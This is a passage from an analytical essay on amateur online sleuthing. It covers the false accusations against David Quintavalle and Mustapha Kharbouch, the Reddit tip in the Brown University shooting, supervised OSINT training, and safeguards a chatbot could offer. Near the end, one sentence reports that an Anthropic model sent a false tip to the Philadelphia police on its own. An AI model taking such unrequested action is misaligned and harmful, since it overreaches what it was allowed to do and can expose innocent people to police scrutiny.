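One video from the Capitol showed a man in a hat with the letters "CFD" throwing a fire extinguisher at police officers. Twitter users decided he was David Quintavalle, a retired Chicago firefighter. Quintavalle had spent the day in Chicago, where he bought groceries and cooked dinner for his wife's birthday. His lawyer gave receipts to the FBI, according to STATter911's *Twitter sleuths wrongly accuse retired firefighter in Capitol riot attack on police* (2021). CBS News' *Former Chicago Firefighter Fights To Clear Name After Being Falsely Blamed* quotes a voicemail from a stranger who called him a murderer and wished him good luck in prison.

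The FBI soon arrested a different retired firefighter, from Chester, Pennsylvania, whose department has the same initials. STATter911's *Mystery solved* (2021) cites a report that someone who knew the man had tipped off the FBI. The crowd had a real clue but, as in the earlier example of the man in the jacket, didn't consider how many people it fitted.

The available evidence suggests that the organised group did not start this accusation. STATter911, a firefighting news site, began receiving messages with Quintavalle's name on Monday 11 January. Fox 32 Chicago's *Retired Chicago firefighter misidentified as Capitol attack suspect* also dates the first threats to that night. The #SeditionHunters hashtag first appeared the next day. By then people were using the hashtag #extinguisherman, according to The Post Millennial (2021), a partisan site relying on a report by the local outlet Patch.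 Some of the accusers may have joined the Sedition Hunters later, and nobody seems to have checked whether the group's early posts repeated the name.

STATter911's editor handled the accusation better than the crowd did. People from across the country had sent him Quintavalle's name, and he saw that it would make a remarkable story, since Quintavalle's son was a police officer. He did not publish it because no official had confirmed it, and he spent two days deleting comments on his Facebook page that named Quintavalle.

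### The Brown University shooting

On 13 December 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. The police took five days to identify him.

| Date | Official investigation | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December | Authorities detain a man, then release him | His name leaks |
| 15 December | The search starts again | X users accuse a student; a Reddit user describes a car |
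| 16 December | The tip centre receives the Reddit post | The accusation spreads despite an official denial |
| 17 December | Police interview the Reddit user | AI-generated images are circulating |
| 18–19 December | Police find the gunman dead and name him on the 18th | The account that first accused the student denies on the 19th that it did so |

Officials made the first mistake. Michigan Public's *Gunman remains at large two days after deadly shooting at Brown University* (2025) reports that authorities detained a 24-year-old man at a hotel about 20 miles away. The FBI's director announced the detention on X and said a team had used phone location data, according to The Daily Signal's *Police to Release Man Detained Over Brown University Mass Shooting*. Late that night, Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, said the evidence now pointed elsewhere. Social media users spread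 the man's picture anyway, along with photographs of someone else with the same name, according to AFP (2025). A man named Naveed Akram had been the victim of a similar mix-up in Sydney that same weekend.

The following day, an anonymous X account posted pictures of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown, beside police images of the suspect. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) describes how others then claimed that his gait matched the suspect's, or falsely stated that the police had identified him as the suspect. As a precaution against harassment, Brown had removed web pages that mentioned Kharbouch. Influencers with millions of followers treated this as suspicious, though the university called such removals a safety measure.

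Neronha dismissed the rumours on 16 December without repeating the name, telling reporters that if the name meant anything, the police would be looking for that person. Kharbouch received death threats and later publicly called the experience "an unimaginable nightmare".

AI-altered pictures circulated. The Center Square reports that on 17 December Providence's police chief urged the public "not to rely on AI-generated images", and AFP writes that officials feared AI-enhanced versions of their pictures would cause more misidentifications. But AFP and Cercone both trace the accusation against Kharbouch to the X account's comparison, and neither connects it to an AI picture or a chatbot. AI may have made some people more confident, but users had already accused Kharbouch based on ordinary photographs and a theory about how someone walked.

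### The tip from Reddit

The useful tip also began as a social media post. On 15 December, a man known publicly only as John wrote on Reddit's Providence forum that the police should look for a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental. *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that other users urged him to contact the FBI, and that he said he had.

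A police report published by the City of Providence (2026) records that the tip centre heard about the post on 16 December from an anonymous source, who spoke of the Reddit user in the third person. It is unclear what happened to John's own report. He might have exaggerated, or his report might have been lost among hundreds of others.

Until then the police had not linked any car to the suspect. Connecticut Public's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* (2025) uses a police affidavit to describe what happened next. Investigators went back through their video and found the Nissan. They had also seen a man interacting with the suspect on video, and asked the public to help find him. Hours later, John approached officers and turned out to be that man. He said he had stood about two feet from the suspect. Number-plate cameras had recorded the car 14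 times, and the rental company's records gave the name Claudio Neves Valente.

Neronha said the tip "blew this case right open". The City of Providence's *Independent review finds Providence response highly effective* instead emphasises the search for witnesses, the handling of tips and the work on video. The city had hired a consulting firm, the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), to conduct the review. Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026) points out that PERF took much of its information from the agencies it was evaluating. Neronha's and the city's accounts are both partly right, since John's tip would have been of little use without the cameras and the rental record.

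AI also helped in this case, but it was the police who used it, late in the search. The plate-reading cameras use AI to pick out details such as a car's colour and damage. They helped detectives narrow thousands of possible vehicles down to two, but only after a person had told the police what to look for. Facial recognition software had already failed because the gunman wore a mask, according to O'Brien.

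### Reporting an observation or publishing a name

John and the people who accused Kharbouch all posted publicly on the same day about the same attack, but they posted different kinds of claims. The accusers described a resemblance they thought they saw in pictures, and their mistake led to death threats against Kharbouch, a student. John described a car and an encounter he had witnessed, which the police could check against video, camera records and a rental agreement. If he was wrong, they would lose some hours and perhaps question an innocent driver.

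The two cases are harder to distinguish by intention. After the police named Neves Valente, the account that had first posted Kharbouch's picture replied that it had only said the student fitted the description, "for tips". But people can send tips to the police privately. Kharbouch's lawyers answered investigators' questions about where the student had been that day, and the police could have asked the same questions after a private report.

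John's post was also risky. It could have prompted the gunman to abandon the car, or sent strangers after another grey Nissan. But posting publicly helped, because somebody else noticed the information and passed it on.

Private reporting also moves work to the police. PERF found that officials received more tips than their systems could handle at first. If each tip takes ten minutes to assess, 1,000 of them take 167 hours. A vague report that somebody looks like the suspect does less harm in a police inbox than on X, but it can still delay police in reaching a useful one.

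Reddit's Providence forum is the best evidence in this case that organisation matters. O'Brien reports that it was largely free of harmful accusations, partly because of its volunteer moderators. The chief moderator remembered the false accusation against Sunil Tripathi and said the forum was wary of witch hunts. Its members presumably had access to the same chatbots and image editors as people on X. However, the two groups differed in other ways besides moderation. The forum's members were locals, some of whom might have seen something, while many of Kharbouch's accusers had political reasons to want a pro-Palestinian student to be guilty.

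### Novices under expert supervision

*OSINT Research Studios* describes a more deliberate test of organisation. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, means investigation with publicly available information. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues spent a semester training 30 university students in five kinds of task for finding and verifying online material, using demonstrations, practice, feedback and self-assessment. Five professionals from journalism, fact-checking, law enforcement and human rights work then each led a session on a real investigation.

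Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave students fairly large tasks so that they could keep track of the context. Other crowdsourcing projects split work into tiny pieces, which is efficient but makes it easy to miss how one clue affects another. The researchers also taught general methods rather than particular software, since investigative tools soon become obsolete. They cite earlier research in which automated methods produced large amounts of unverifiable information of little use to experts. A chatbot that lists fifty possible suspects would create the same problem.

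The experts, who took part in the sessions themselves, called them productive and praised the speed, safety, quality and quantity of the students' work and how the students adapted to feedback. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' evaluation was qualitative, so it can't show whether supervised students would name fewer innocent people than an unsupervised crowd, and motivated students on a course are also easier to direct than angry strangers.

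Some evidence supports training and supervision. In one experiment on difficult web searches, every kind of training improved performance, and studying an expert's example improved accuracy most. In a project called CrowdSolve, 250 true-crime enthusiasts worked on two unsolved cases over a weekend while police and other experts tightly controlled the information. The evidence on speed is less encouraging. One study found that ordinary people did worse than professional fact-checkers at rating news in real time.

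### Which safeguards a chatbot could supply

The most common safeguard in these cases is to keep names out of public view. Independent review is less common, and none of the amateur groups is known to have required its members to look for evidence that a suspect was innocent. In the cases of Quintavalle and Kharbouch, lawyers and investigators dealt with that evidence.

| Safeguard | Example | What a chatbot could do |
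|---|---|---|
| Report names privately | The Sedition Hunters' posters | Decline to name anyone and help write a tip |
| Keep faces apart from names | The Capitol face-comparison site | Describe a picture without identifying the person |
| Have somebody else review the work | Experts leading trained students | Find gaps in the reasoning |
| Look for contrary evidence | Investigators asking where Kharbouch had been | Search for alibis and denials already online |
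| Remove accusations | Providence's Reddit moderators | Flag posts for a moderator |

Chatbots could do the first two fairly easily if developers built them to. A chatbot could ask a user, "Did you see this yourself?" and suggest leaving out any name based only on a resemblance. But making tips easier to write could also flood the police with them, and software can send false tips by itself, as an Anthropic model did to the Philadelphia police.

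The value of further review depends on whether the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose a crowd proposes 20 names, one of them correct, and a reviewer approves the right name 90 percent of the time and each wrong name 20 percent of the time. After one review, 0.9 correct names and 3.8 wrong ones remain on average, so only 19 percent of the approved names are right. A second reviewer with the same error rates but independent errors would raise this to 52 percent, and a third to 83 percent. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 19 percent. A chatbot that has read the crowd's posts may make nearly the same mistakes. People with no stake in the answer, like the crowd workers in *Second Opinion*, would probably be more independent.

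A chatbot searching for contrary evidence can also find only what is online. It could have found Neronha's denial on 16 December, but not Quintavalle's receipts before his lawyer produced them, and it cannot delete an accusation from somebody else's forum.

### Groups that nobody studied

Researchers and reporters pay attention to organised amateurs mostly when they succeed. Yu and colleagues chose a community that was notable for its contributions to arrests and, unlike most similar gatherings, was still active after a year. A group that adopted the same rules but identified nobody and broke up after two weeks would probably not have been studied. John's post is famous because it described the right car. Other people may have described the wrong car just as confidently that week, but reporters had no reason to write about them.

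Private reporting also hides mistakes. Journalists can count the wrong names a disorganised crowd publishes, but outsiders can't see the wrong names an organised group sends to the FBI, even though agents may have questioned innocent people because of them. Those people are still much better off than Quintavalle or Kharbouch, so the rule against publishing names can reduce harm without making a group any more accurate.
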